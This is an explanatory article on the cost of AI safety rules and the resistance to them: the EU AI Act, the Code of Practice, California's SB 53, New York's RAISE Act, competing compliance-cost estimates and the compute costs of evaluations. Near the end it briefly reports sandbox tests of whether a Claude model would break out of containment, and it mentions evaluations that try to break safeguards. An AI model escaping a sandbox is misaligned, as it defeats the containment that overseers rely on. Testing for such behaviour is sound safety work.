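# Cost and resistance to AI safety standards and evaluation requirements

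## What the standards ask for and who has to meet them

AI safety standards and evaluation requirements call for a company to test an AI system, record how it built the system, control the risks it finds and show the evidence to someone else. Some are laws enforced by fines. Others are voluntary technical standards or promises made by the company itself. The European Union, California and New York have adopted such laws since 2024, and the companies that must comply often object to the cost.

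TechRound's *Experts Comment*, a collection of views on the EU's AI Act, gives the example of a three-person start-up that builds CV-screening software and faces the same requirements as a 10,000-person company with an identical product. This is because the Act sets duties by type of product and takes little account of company size. One of those duties is a conformity assessment, which shows that a product meets the legal requirements before it is sold. TechRound puts the cost of the assessment at six figures.

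The example is hypothetical and needs some correction. Both firms do have the same list of duties, but the Act as amended in July 2026 lets a small firm use a simplified documentation form and scale its internal procedures to its size, provided that the level of protection does not drop. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text. Article 43 also lets a maker of recruitment software carry out the conformity assessment itself, so the start-up will spend money on its own staff and advisers but owe no fee to an outside certifier. The duties do not apply until December 2027.

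### How a requirement comes to bind a firm

A legal requirement is a duty set by statute. A public authority can fine a firm that breaches it or keep the firm's product off the market. Laws on AI tend to state these duties broadly. For instance, the AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes a technical standard as a document in which a standards body sets out requirements, test methods and forms of documentation precisely enough for an outsider to check and repeat the work. Standards are voluntary, but under EU law a product that complies with a harmonised standard listed in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. According to the European Commission, this "presumption of conformity" leaves public authorities with the burden of proving otherwise. A firm that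 doesn't follow the standard has to document what it did instead and be ready to defend it, so for a small firm without lawyers the standard is close to compulsory.

That is why late standards cost money. The law that amended the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives the late preparation of standards as one reason compliance was more burdensome than expected. Digital Poland's *We are at risk of regulatory failure* (2025) adds the smaller complaint that firms must pay even to read a standard.

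A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes in public, alone or with others. It binds the company through reputation, or through a contract if a customer insists on one. A legislature can also turn the promise into law, as California has.

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold, and a developer can run one on its own model. In an audit, an outside body checks whether the developer meets a standard and whether its safety claims are true. Either is compulsory only when a law, a standard or a contract requires it. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations from the makers of the most capable models. For some regulated products, such as medical devices, EU law also requires an assessment by an accredited assessor, called a notified body, before the manufacturer can sell the product.

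### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

Most AI systems carry few or no duties under the Act, as National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* points out. The heavy duties fall on "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026). It may be a safety component of a product that already needs outside assessment under EU product law, such as a lift or a medical device. Or its purpose may fall within one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment (including CV screening), access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

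Most of the work falls on the provider, the firm that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. For the start-up, the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces comes down to the following tasks:

- identify the risks of the software, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable;
- examine the training data for gaps and for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination;
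- test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance;
- build in automatic logging, and a way for a person to override or stop the system;
- write instructions that state how accurate the system is and where it may fail;
- draw up technical documentation, complete the conformity assessment, sign a declaration, affix the CE mark and register the system.

The provider must manage all this through a quality management system, which consists of the written procedures, roles and records by which a firm controls how it designs, tests and monitors a product. The Act lists thirteen things the system must cover, from design control to the reporting of serious incidents. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years and the logs for at least six months.

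Providers choose their own test thresholds, which must suit the system's purpose. Two firms with the same product can therefore do very different amounts of testing and both believe they comply. Because the law does not specify how much testing is enough, any cost estimate has to assume an amount.

An employer that buys the software is a deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Its duties are lighter, such as following the instructions and putting competent people in charge of oversight. But a deployer can become a provider without intending to if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. A company that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants takes on all the provider duties listed above. The original developer then has to hand over documentation and give technical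 access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models that can perform many tasks and that other firms build products on. These rules depend on how much computation went into training, and CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reports two thresholds. Above 10^23 operations, a provider must document its model and comply with EU copyright law. Above 10^25, the EU treats the model as posing "systemic risk", and the provider must also evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and tampering.

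The law states these requirements in a few lines. The EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, spells out what they could mean in practice. Its safety and security chapter is the most detailed text on frontier models among those described here. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) goes through it measure by measure.

A company that signs first writes a framework in which it defines tiers of risk in measurable terms, states which tiers it will accept, and names the people responsible. The framework must be ready at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, receives it unredacted. The company must then always assess four risks, which CSET lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.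 For each risk, it writes scenarios, runs evaluations, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The evaluations can include benchmarks, attempts to break the safeguards, and "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

If a risk falls outside the accepted tiers, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It may release the model only once every risk is acceptable, and it sends the AI Office a report on this process before release. After release, the company monitors the model and gives independent evaluators free access to it, including versions with few safeguards, with an exception for similarly safe models. It reports the most serious incidents within days.

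The company decides how much risk is acceptable, but CSET observes that under the Code it can no longer change that limit shortly before a launch.

No company has to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty, because regulators will treat following the Code as a sign of compliance with the AI Act. OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support in July 2025, while Meta said it would not sign. Meta still has to meet the Act's requirements, and regulators may well judge its alternative measures against the Code.

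### California and New York

The American laws cover fewer companies. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

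A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk and what it does about the results. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new model, the developer must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report safety concerns.

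Smaller frontier developers publish a much shorter report, with details such as the release date and intended uses. They must also report incidents, although the clause on civil penalties names only large developers.

New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final text from the New York State Senate shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also requires large developers to file a statement of ownership and contacts every two years and to pay a share of the state's costs for running the scheme. The responsible office can add reporting duties by regulation. Universities doing academic research are exempt.

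Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law prescribes a particular test. Under both, a large developer violates the law if it breaks its own framework. Developers can therefore comply cheaply by promising little, but any demanding evaluations they promise become a legal duty. They can weaken their promises later, but must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

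### Company frameworks and ISO/IEC 42001

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The leading developers had these frameworks before any law required them. The frameworks vary in quality, and a company can usually rewrite its own at will except where the two American laws or the EU Code apply.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers a much wider range of organisations, since it is meant for any that develop, provide or use AI. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. It describes a management system that includes a policy, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and regular management reviews. It does not set a score that models must reach. Organisations can hire a certification body to audit them against the standard, and some do because customers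 ask for a certificate. The certificate does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

The dates and maximum penalties below come from Mondaq (2026) and artificialintelligenceact.eu for the EU, from AGORA and Alston & Bird (2026) for California, and from the State Senate's text for New York.

| Requirement | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
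| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | The same |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 | The same |
| Code of Practice | On signing | None of its own |
| SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
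| Company safety framework | On publication | None, except through SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | By choice | None; the firm may lose its certificate |

For small and medium-sized firms, Article 99 of the AI Act reverses the rule and caps the fine at the lower of the two amounts. A start-up with €1 million in turnover would risk at most €30,000 for breaching the high-risk duties, which is less than the six-figure cost in TechRound's example. Being kept off the market would hurt it more than the fine. For large developers, $1 million is a small sum, equal to 0.2% of California's $500 million revenue threshold for that category.

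### Who the practitioners are

"Practitioners" here means the people who have to put these rules into practice inside a company. Company leaders set the budget and the release date. Engineers and researchers build the logging, run the evaluations and write most of the technical documentation. Compliance staff turn legal text into tasks and keep the records. In a three-person start-up, the same people do all of this.

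Many organisations have barely begun preparing for the AI Act. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed 15 practitioners about the Act. About 40% were experimenting with implementation or adapting their processes, and only one organisation had its internal requirements fully in place. Seven respondents spent under ten hours a month on obligations such as the AI Act and the EU's data protection law. That figure is a poor guide to the eventual workload because the sample is small and the Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply.

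*Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that small firms lack the skilled staff to interpret complex technical standards, and that large multinationals dominate the committees that write them. The July 2026 amendments extended several of the Act's concessions for small firms to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees and with turnover or assets below a set limit.

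Open-source developers, who release their models or software for anyone to use and modify, are exempt from some requirements. The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, fall under one of its prohibitions or are subject to its transparency duties. The Code of Practice waives its documentation commitments for open models that pose no systemic risk. SB 53 has no open-source exemption. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so a developer that releases a frontier model openly must file the same reports as one that sells access.

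## Estimating what documentation and quality management cost, and checking the estimate

Much of what the AI Act requires of providers of high-risk systems is office work, such as writing procedures, keeping records and answering an auditor's questions. Governments have a standard way of estimating the cost of such work. They list the tasks a rule creates, estimate the hours for each, and multiply by an hourly wage and by the number of times a year the task is done. Then they add outside fees and subtract the cost of anything firms would have done without the rule.

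*Cost to one firm = (hours × wage × times per year, summed over all tasks) + outside fees − what the firm would have spent anyway*

*Cost to the economy = cost to one firm × number of firms in scope*

The method comes from the Netherlands and goes by the name of Standard Cost Model. Almost all EU governments use some version of it.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates the cost of one small requirement. Under the original Act, a provider whose system is exempt from the high-risk category must still enter it in an EU database. The Commission allowed 2.5 hours for this at €40 an hour, or €100 per provider, and multiplied by 1,485 providers to get €148,500 a year. The hours are plausible, but the number of providers is much less certain. The Commission started with a survey-based figure of 222,750 European firms that use AI, then assumed, without survey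 data, that a third of them also develop it, that a tenth of those make high-risk systems, and that a fifth of those qualify for the exemption.

A firm writes its procedures once but pays every year for the person who keeps them up to date, so an estimate should list set-up and yearly costs separately. The formula suits paperwork better than testing frontier models, where computing and scarce specialists make up more of the cost.

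### The high-risk example worked through

Most European cost figures go back to one study, which the Brussels think tank CEPS led for the Commission. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of five requirements from a 2020 Commission White Paper: training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness.

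They based their estimate on an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They counted 343 hours of work on it, from reading the rules to correcting errors in the data, and multiplied by €32, the average hourly rate in the EU's information and communication sector, to get €10,977. They then added €500 for data, €5,000 for security testing and €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time. The total is €29,277, or 17.22% of the development cost.

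Most of the experts at one of the study's workshops thought €32 was too low a wage for AI specialists. Doubling the wage would raise the total to about €53,000, but it would also make the product more expensive to develop, so the percentage would rise by a smaller proportion than the total. Renda and colleagues also call the €29,277 an annual cost but divide it by a one-off development cost. A firm would not repeat all of this work every year for the same product.

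The 17.22% applies to a firm that starts from nothing. To allow for existing practice, Renda and colleagues ranked industries by how intensively they use data, assumed that the best-prepared one (IT) would save half the cost, and assumed that the others would largely catch up by 2025. The average saving was 36%, which lowers the cost to €18,629, or 11%. This estimate rests on guesses, but leaving the saving out would also mean guessing that firms currently test and document nothing.

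The quality management system is an additional cost. To estimate it, the study relied on a single source, Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips, who described a company of 100 employees bringing one medical device to market. Six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey thought his numbers were the most realistic. The table lists them, and its last column applies them to the CV-screening start-up, which needs no outside assessor.

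| Item | Firm with no system | Firm with a system | Does the start-up need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up or upgrade the quality management system | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 | Yes |
| Train staff | €1,600 | €1,070 | Yes |
| Outside audit of the system | €32,550–65,100 | €32,550–65,100 | No |
| Set up an information security system | €30,000 | €30,000 | Good practice |
| Outside audit of the security system | €32,550 | €32,550 | No |
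| Compile evidence | €3,200 | €3,200 | Yes |
| Document one product | €10,000–30,000 | €10,000–30,000 | Yes |
| Outside review of that documentation | €3,000–7,500 | €3,000–7,500 | No |
| **Total set-up** | **€193,000–330,050** | **€117,750–174,800** | |
| Yearly outside audit | €9,000 | €9,000 | No |
| Yearly upkeep by one full-time employee | €62,400 | €62,400 | Part of it |
| **Total per year** | **€71,400** | **€71,400** | |

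The well-known range of €193,000 to €330,000 covers a security system, several outside audits and the paperwork for one product, as well as a quality management system. The yearly total for a firm that already has a system is too high. Renda and colleagues include €62,400 for upkeep in their table, but their text treats this as money the firm spends anyway, which would leave only the €9,000 audit.

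For smaller companies, the estimate treats about half of most set-up items as fixed and scales the other half with the number of employees. A start-up with three employees and no outside audits would spend roughly €64,000 to €115,000 on set-up and €62,400 a year on upkeep. If its product cost €170,000 to build, the five requirements would add €29,000, bringing the first-year total to between €155,000 and €207,000. This total counts some costs twice, because the €29,000 and the set-up and upkeep figures both include staff time and documentation.

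A company of three is unlikely to hire a fourth person just for compliance. If a founder spends one day a week on it instead, the total drops by about €50,000, and the simpler procedures that the amended Act allows should lower it further. So TechRound's "six figures" is believable as a first-year total. But the estimate understates the cost to small firms, because Renda and colleagues left out outside legal advice, which small firms buy more often than large ones, and did not estimate the income lost while a product waits for approval.

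### From the same study to €400,000 and €31 billion

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, published a far more alarming estimate. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the cost to a typical small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system at up to €400,000. Both cost figures came from the CEPS study.

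In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS suspected that Mueller had simply added €330,000 for set-up to €71,400 for a year's maintenance, and objected that the full sum falls only on a firm with no quality management system. CEPS is right about who bears the full sum, but its suspicion is a little unfair, since the study itself gives €401,450 as the upper first-year cost for a company of 100 employees without a system.

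Mueller's mistake was about the size of the company. Tech Monitor reports that his "small business" has up to 50 employees or a turnover of €10 million. For a company with 50 employees, Renda and colleagues calculated a cost of €216,000 to €319,000 without an existing quality management system, and €159,000 to €202,000 with one.

The same error also inflates Mueller's estimate, quoted by Portfolio Adviser, that the Act would cut a European firm's profit by 40%. He subtracted €400,000 from a €1 million profit on turnover of €10 million. By the study's figures for 50 employees, the firm would lose 16% to 32% of its profit in the first year and at most 7% in later years, which is still a lot of money for a small company.

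The remaining disagreement is about the baseline. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*, Commission staff left quality management out of their assessment because most companies that make AI systems already have it, and they called counting it "misleading". Mueller counted its full cost. The CEPS study partly supports both sides. Its experts said that most established medical device companies have a quality management system, but that small firms are less likely to. The Commission's own assessment estimated about €10,000 per high-risk system for a firm that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Commission's and Mueller's estimates for the same product differ by a factor of more than 20, mostly because of whether the firm is assumed to have a quality management system already.

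The €31 billion estimate depends on how much of the AI market the Act covers. Mueller applied the 17% overhead to all AI spending. CEPS replied that the duties apply only to high-risk systems, which it had assumed make up 10% of the market; the Commission expected 5–15%. The totals below are sums of the study's yearly EU figures for 2021 to 2025. The 35% row is a simple rescaling.

| Assumptions | EU total, 2021–2025 |
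|---|---|
| Every AI system in scope, firms start from nothing | €31.3 billion |
| 35% in scope, firms start from nothing | €11.0 billion |
| 10% in scope, firms start from nothing | €3.1 billion |
| 10% in scope, existing practice subtracted | €2.4 billion |
| The same, with slower growth of the AI market | €1.0 billion |

The 35% is Mueller's figure for the share of the economy in "high-risk" sectors. CEPS called it far too broad, because the Act treats only particular uses within a sector as high-risk, such as software that grades students. But even if the 35% were right, his total should have been about €11 billion. The CEPS total has an omission too. It would rise from €2.4 billion to €4.4 billion if an outside body had to examine every high-risk system. The high-risk duties ended up not applying in any of those five years.

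The predicted fall in investment is even less well supported. A product that costs 17% more to develop may attract less investment, but how much less depends on how investors react, which can't be calculated from the cost formula. In its summary of the report, ITIF (2021) lists deterred investment in European start-ups among the effects the estimate excludes.

### German figures and the Digital Omnibus

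The €31 billion figure was still being cited five years later. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who heads the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argued for moving machinery and medical devices out of the Act's stricter regime. She wrote that a company with 50 workers that makes an AI tool in one of these industries would face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 and then up to €150,000 a year.

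Bonefeld-Dahl's footnotes show where her range comes from. The €320,000 is the CEPS study's highest figure for a company with 50 employees and no quality management system. Most established makers of medical devices have such a system, and for them the study's range is €159,000 to €202,000. The €600,000 comes from a 2025 study by the German AI Association, which estimated €300,000 a year for operations, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. Half of this "initial" cost therefore recurs every year, and Bonefeld-Dahl adds further yearly costs to it.

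Even so, the German figure for certification, more than €200,000, is about twice what Renda and colleagues allowed for all outside audits and reviews in the first year, and the €100,000 for personnel is well above their €62,400. Both differences suggest that the CEPS figures are too low for a firm that needs outside certification, and the complaint about the €32 wage points in the same direction.

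The Commission published new estimates in November 2025, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, the package that led to the amendments of July 2026. The staff working document states that no reliable figures for compliance costs existed because most of the Act did not yet apply. It still estimates that the changes would save €297 million to €433 million a year, and it includes the formulas, so anyone can check the calculation.

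The largest item is AI literacy. The Act required companies to make sure their staff understand the AI they use, and the Commission wanted to replace this duty with encouragement. It estimated the saving at €223 million, more than half of even the higher total, by multiplying 222,750 firms by €1,000. In a Commission survey of 44 companies that had pledged to comply early, 36% put the extra cost somewhere between nothing and €10,000 a year. Commission staff chose €1,000, which no firm had reported, because large companies were overrepresented in the survey and many firms would train their people anyway. If the true average were €300, the saving would shrink to €67 million.

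Another €68 million to €204 million in estimated savings comes from delaying the high-risk duties until technical standards are ready. The Commission multiplied its earlier estimate of total costs, €200 million to €600 million a year, by 34%, the average increase that surveyed firms expected if they had to comply without standards. About 40% of respondents could not give a number, and the 34% appears to count them as expecting no increase, which would understate the saving. The average among those who answered is about 57%. The Commission also overstates the saving by listing it as recurring every year, although the postponement ends in 2027 for some systems and 2028 for the rest.

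Simpler documentation would save small mid-caps €2.5 million, based on 1,250 firms each saving a quarter of €8,000. That €8,000 matches the CEPS figures for record-keeping and user information, so the new estimate still relies on the old €32 wage. The Commission gave no euro figure for the savings from letting some 7,000 more small firms use a simplified quality management system, even though quality management is the most expensive item in the CEPS study. If simplification saved each of these firms a quarter of the €80,000 set-up cost, the one-off saving would be €140 million, though firms that already have a system would save much less.

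### American estimates

Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required companies with very large AI models or computing clusters to report every quarter. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, examined the bureau's estimate that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total, spread over "between zero and 15 companies". With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about 83 hours per report. This is the lowest average consistent with the bureau's total, since fewer companies would mean more hours for each, such as 1,000 hours with five companies.

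The bureau did not convert the hours into dollars. At $100.61 an hour, the wage that economists in California assumed for lawyers, 333 hours would cost about $33,500. Trade associations protested that the bureau's total of 5,000 hours for all companies was far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company guessed that each company would spend $570,000 to $815,500. At the lawyers' wage, even the lower figure would pay for nearly 5,700 hours at a single company, which is more than the bureau's total. Neither side had measured the actual hours or costs. Official estimates of this kind also have a poor record. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

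California's estimate covers a privacy rule that requires businesses to tell people before using software to make significant decisions about them, for instance on jobs or housing, and to let them opt out. Economists working for the state assumed that a programmer would need 240 to 360 hours at $91.14 an hour to make the changes, which comes to $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year. They estimated that later years would cost 15–30% of that. They based the hours on their own reading of the rule and on what industry experts had told them about other rules.

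They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law would have to comply, so they tried 25%, 50% and 100% and averaged the results to get a first-year total of $835 million. Using the low value at each step gives $286 million, and using the high value gives $1.7 billion.

Rinehart dislikes the averaging and prefers to assume that every business must comply. That assumption makes sense as an upper limit, but using it as a best guess repeats Mueller's error, because the rule covers only businesses that use such software for significant decisions.

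A bigger problem is that his ten-year totals look far too high. Using the state's own numbers and a 2% discount rate, Rinehart estimates that the rule would cost $18 billion to $28 billion over ten years. But $835 million in the first year and at most $250 million in each of the next nine add up to at most $3.1 billion, even before discounting. His other ten-year totals also look about ten times too high, which makes them unreliable, but his hourly figures don't have this problem.

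Rinehart also tried a new method. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours.

| Rule, first-year hours per firm | Official | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting rule | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |
| California, automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |

Rinehart concludes that officials probably underestimate the burden. The first-year figures are more mixed. ChatGPT's estimates are below the official number for the federal rule and mostly below it for California's, and the answers for the federal rule differ by a factor of four. The basic weakness is that nobody had complied with these rules yet, so he had no recorded hours against which to test the models. Using newer models would not fix this. A chatbot can produce a useful list of tasks that an official forgot, but its estimate of the hours is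 just another opinion. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and offers them as a gut check.

The largest American figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies. In November 2025 it estimated that overriding state AI laws would save $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the saving would go to the federal budget, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue CCIA expects because companies would adopt AI faster. The figure therefore doesn't measure what firms spend on complying with state laws. CCIA supplied the assumptions about adoption and productivity itself.

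### How forecasts compare with measured costs

No one can yet compare these forecasts with what firms end up paying, but economists have made that comparison for older rules. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared agencies' forecasts with existing measurements of the actual cost for 25 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. The forecast was too high for 12 rules and too low for 6.

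The journal version, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), covers 28 rules and counts a forecast as accurate if it falls within 25% of the measured cost. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, reports that 15 forecasts were too high, 3 too low and 11 accurate. These counts add up to 29 rather than 28, but overestimates still clearly outnumber underestimates. Simpson also describes a 2005 review by the White House budget office that found a more even split among 40 rules, with 16 forecasts too high, 12 too low and 12 about right. Nine of the review's cases came from Harrington and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent.

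Forecasts can be too high because firms find cheaper ways to comply than anyone expected, or because agencies soften a rule after estimating its cost or deliberately publish the highest plausible figure. Companies complain loudly about estimates that are too low but not about those that are too high, so agencies tend to correct only the low ones. Forecasts can be too low because analysts leave out costs. In one case that Harrington and colleagues describe, the Environmental Protection Agency estimated the cost of waste rules without counting batteries and fluorescent lamps, an omission worth some $200 million. Forecasts also tend to leave out senior managers' time. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts is a well-known case of a rule that cost far more than its regulator had expected.

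Harrington and colleagues also separated the cost per unit, such as one plant or one tonne of pollution, from the total cost. Agencies overestimated the unit cost about as often as they underestimated it. Their estimates of the total were too high mainly because the rules reduced pollution less than forecast, so the benefits were probably smaller than forecast too. Sometimes the shortfall occurred because firms did not comply. In the European dispute, too, the total depends much more on the number of systems in scope than on the hours per system.

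Industry estimates have been less accurate. Simpson cites a 1997 study of 12 rules in which every industry forecast was too high, and 11 were more than double the actual cost. Early industry estimates for sulphur dioxide reached $1,500 a tonne, but permits later traded at around $150.

Simpson shows why the evidence does not justify marking down every official estimate. Suppose nine rules cost 80 each and a tenth costs 280. The average is 100, so an agency that forecasts 100 for every rule is right on average but too high nine times out of ten. Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost misleads in a similar way. If a rule forecast to cost 100 is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, the forecast has no bias, but the ratios are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33.

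Simpson then ran a regression on the 18 pairs of forecast and measured costs he could find, and found no statistically significant bias in the forecasts. With so few pairs, the regression could easily miss a moderate bias. He mainly concludes that the forecasts are inaccurate and that careful follow-up studies are rare. Ten years later, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, could draw on peer-reviewed studies for only 13 significant Environmental Protection Agency rules.

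These rules mostly made firms buy equipment or change a production process, whereas the AI Act mostly makes them spend staff time, so the percentages may not apply to it. Some of the causes of inaccurate estimates clearly do apply. The CEPS study estimated the cost of proposals in a White Paper, and legislators have repeatedly changed the requirements since then, adding the literacy duty, letting most high-risk providers assess themselves, and simplifying the paperwork for small firms.

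### Questions to put to an estimate

- Who is in scope? Ask what share of firms or products the author multiplied by, and whether anyone counted them.
- Does the firm already have a quality management system? In the CEPS study this changes the set-up cost by €75,000 or more.
- Is the figure for set-up, for one year, or for both added together?
- How large is the firm, and does the estimate describe a firm of that size?
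- Who supplied the hours, and had that person done the work? An interview with one expert can sit behind a number that dozens of people repeat.
- What wage did the author use, and could the firm hire anyone at that wage?
- Does the law require the outside audits in the estimate, or may the firm assess itself?
- Which version of the rule did the author price?
- What did the author leave out? Legal advice and delay are the usual omissions, and both can be large.
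- Do the inputs reproduce the total? A calculator is enough to find an error of a factor of ten.

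## Estimating what evaluations, audits and safeguards cost

An estimate for testing a frontier model has to add up more than staff hours and wages:

*Cost of testing one model = building the tests + (tasks × repeats × cost per run) + grading + human experts and comparison groups + outside auditors*

The formula leaves out the cost of running safeguards for as long as the model is in use and the cost of any delay to the release caused by testing. Either can exceed the total cost of testing.

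### Computing, repeated runs and grading

The EvalEval Coalition's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the most detailed public figures on computing costs. One example is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents (models that use tools and work through a task in many steps). The project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, each a single attempt at one task. The runs covered nine models and nine benchmarks, on subjects such as coding, web browsing and customer service.

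The average cost was $1.84 per run, or about $4,400 to put one model through all nine benchmarks. One pass through the GAIA benchmark cost between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model, how much text it could process, and the software that connected it to its tools. Spending more did not reliably produce better results. On a set of web tasks, one agent cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%.

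The $4,400 pays for only one attempt at each task, and an agent's results can vary between attempts. The EvalEval Coalition cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance can drop from 60% on one attempt to 25% when the agent has to succeed eight times in a row. Running the whole exercise eight times would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model.

Even eight repeats are too few to rule out a rare failure, which safety tests are often meant to find. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without misbehaviour, because 0.999^3,000 is roughly 0.05. At $1.84 per run, this costs about $5,500.

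Meeting the same standard of proof costs far more when tasks are longer. PaperBench asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and one evaluation on all 20 costs about $9,500. The agent's own work costs $8,000, grading by a second AI model costs $1,320, and rented hardware accounts for the rest. At roughly $470 per paper, 3,000 runs on single papers would cost $1.4 million. The grading figure assumes a cheap model. Grading with a stronger one, OpenAI's o1, would cost about $16,600, twice as much as the agent's work.

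These are small sums for a large developer. The EvalEval Coalition puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so $36,000 of repeated tests adds less than 0.1%. Current research budgets are much larger. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the filing to estimate that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That is about $33 million a day, so the $320,000 exercise would cost as much as 14 minutes of this computing.

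A university group with $50,000 a year for computing could put one model through the nine benchmarks eight times and have $14,000 left. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three attempts each, would cost more than three years of that budget. Outsiders can therefore be unable to afford to check a developer's results, even when the developer would hardly notice the price.

The leaderboard's benchmarks measure general skill, so its costs are only a rough guide to the cost of testing for dangerous capabilities. Its costs also cover only finished models, whereas a developer may test many intermediate versions during training. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) guessed that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. He also found that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor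 of 9 to 900 a year, so the dollar figures above will soon be out of date. The total cost of evaluation will not necessarily fall, because many models do better with more computing, and testers have to pay for that computing to find out what the newest model can do.

### Building the tests and paying experts

Building an evaluation is mostly a fixed cost, because a developer can reuse the test set for later models. PaperBench has 8,316 separate grading criteria for its 20 papers. If each took ten minutes to write and check, the list alone would take nearly 1,400 hours of skilled work. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) to see whether Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, would break out, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*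 (2026).

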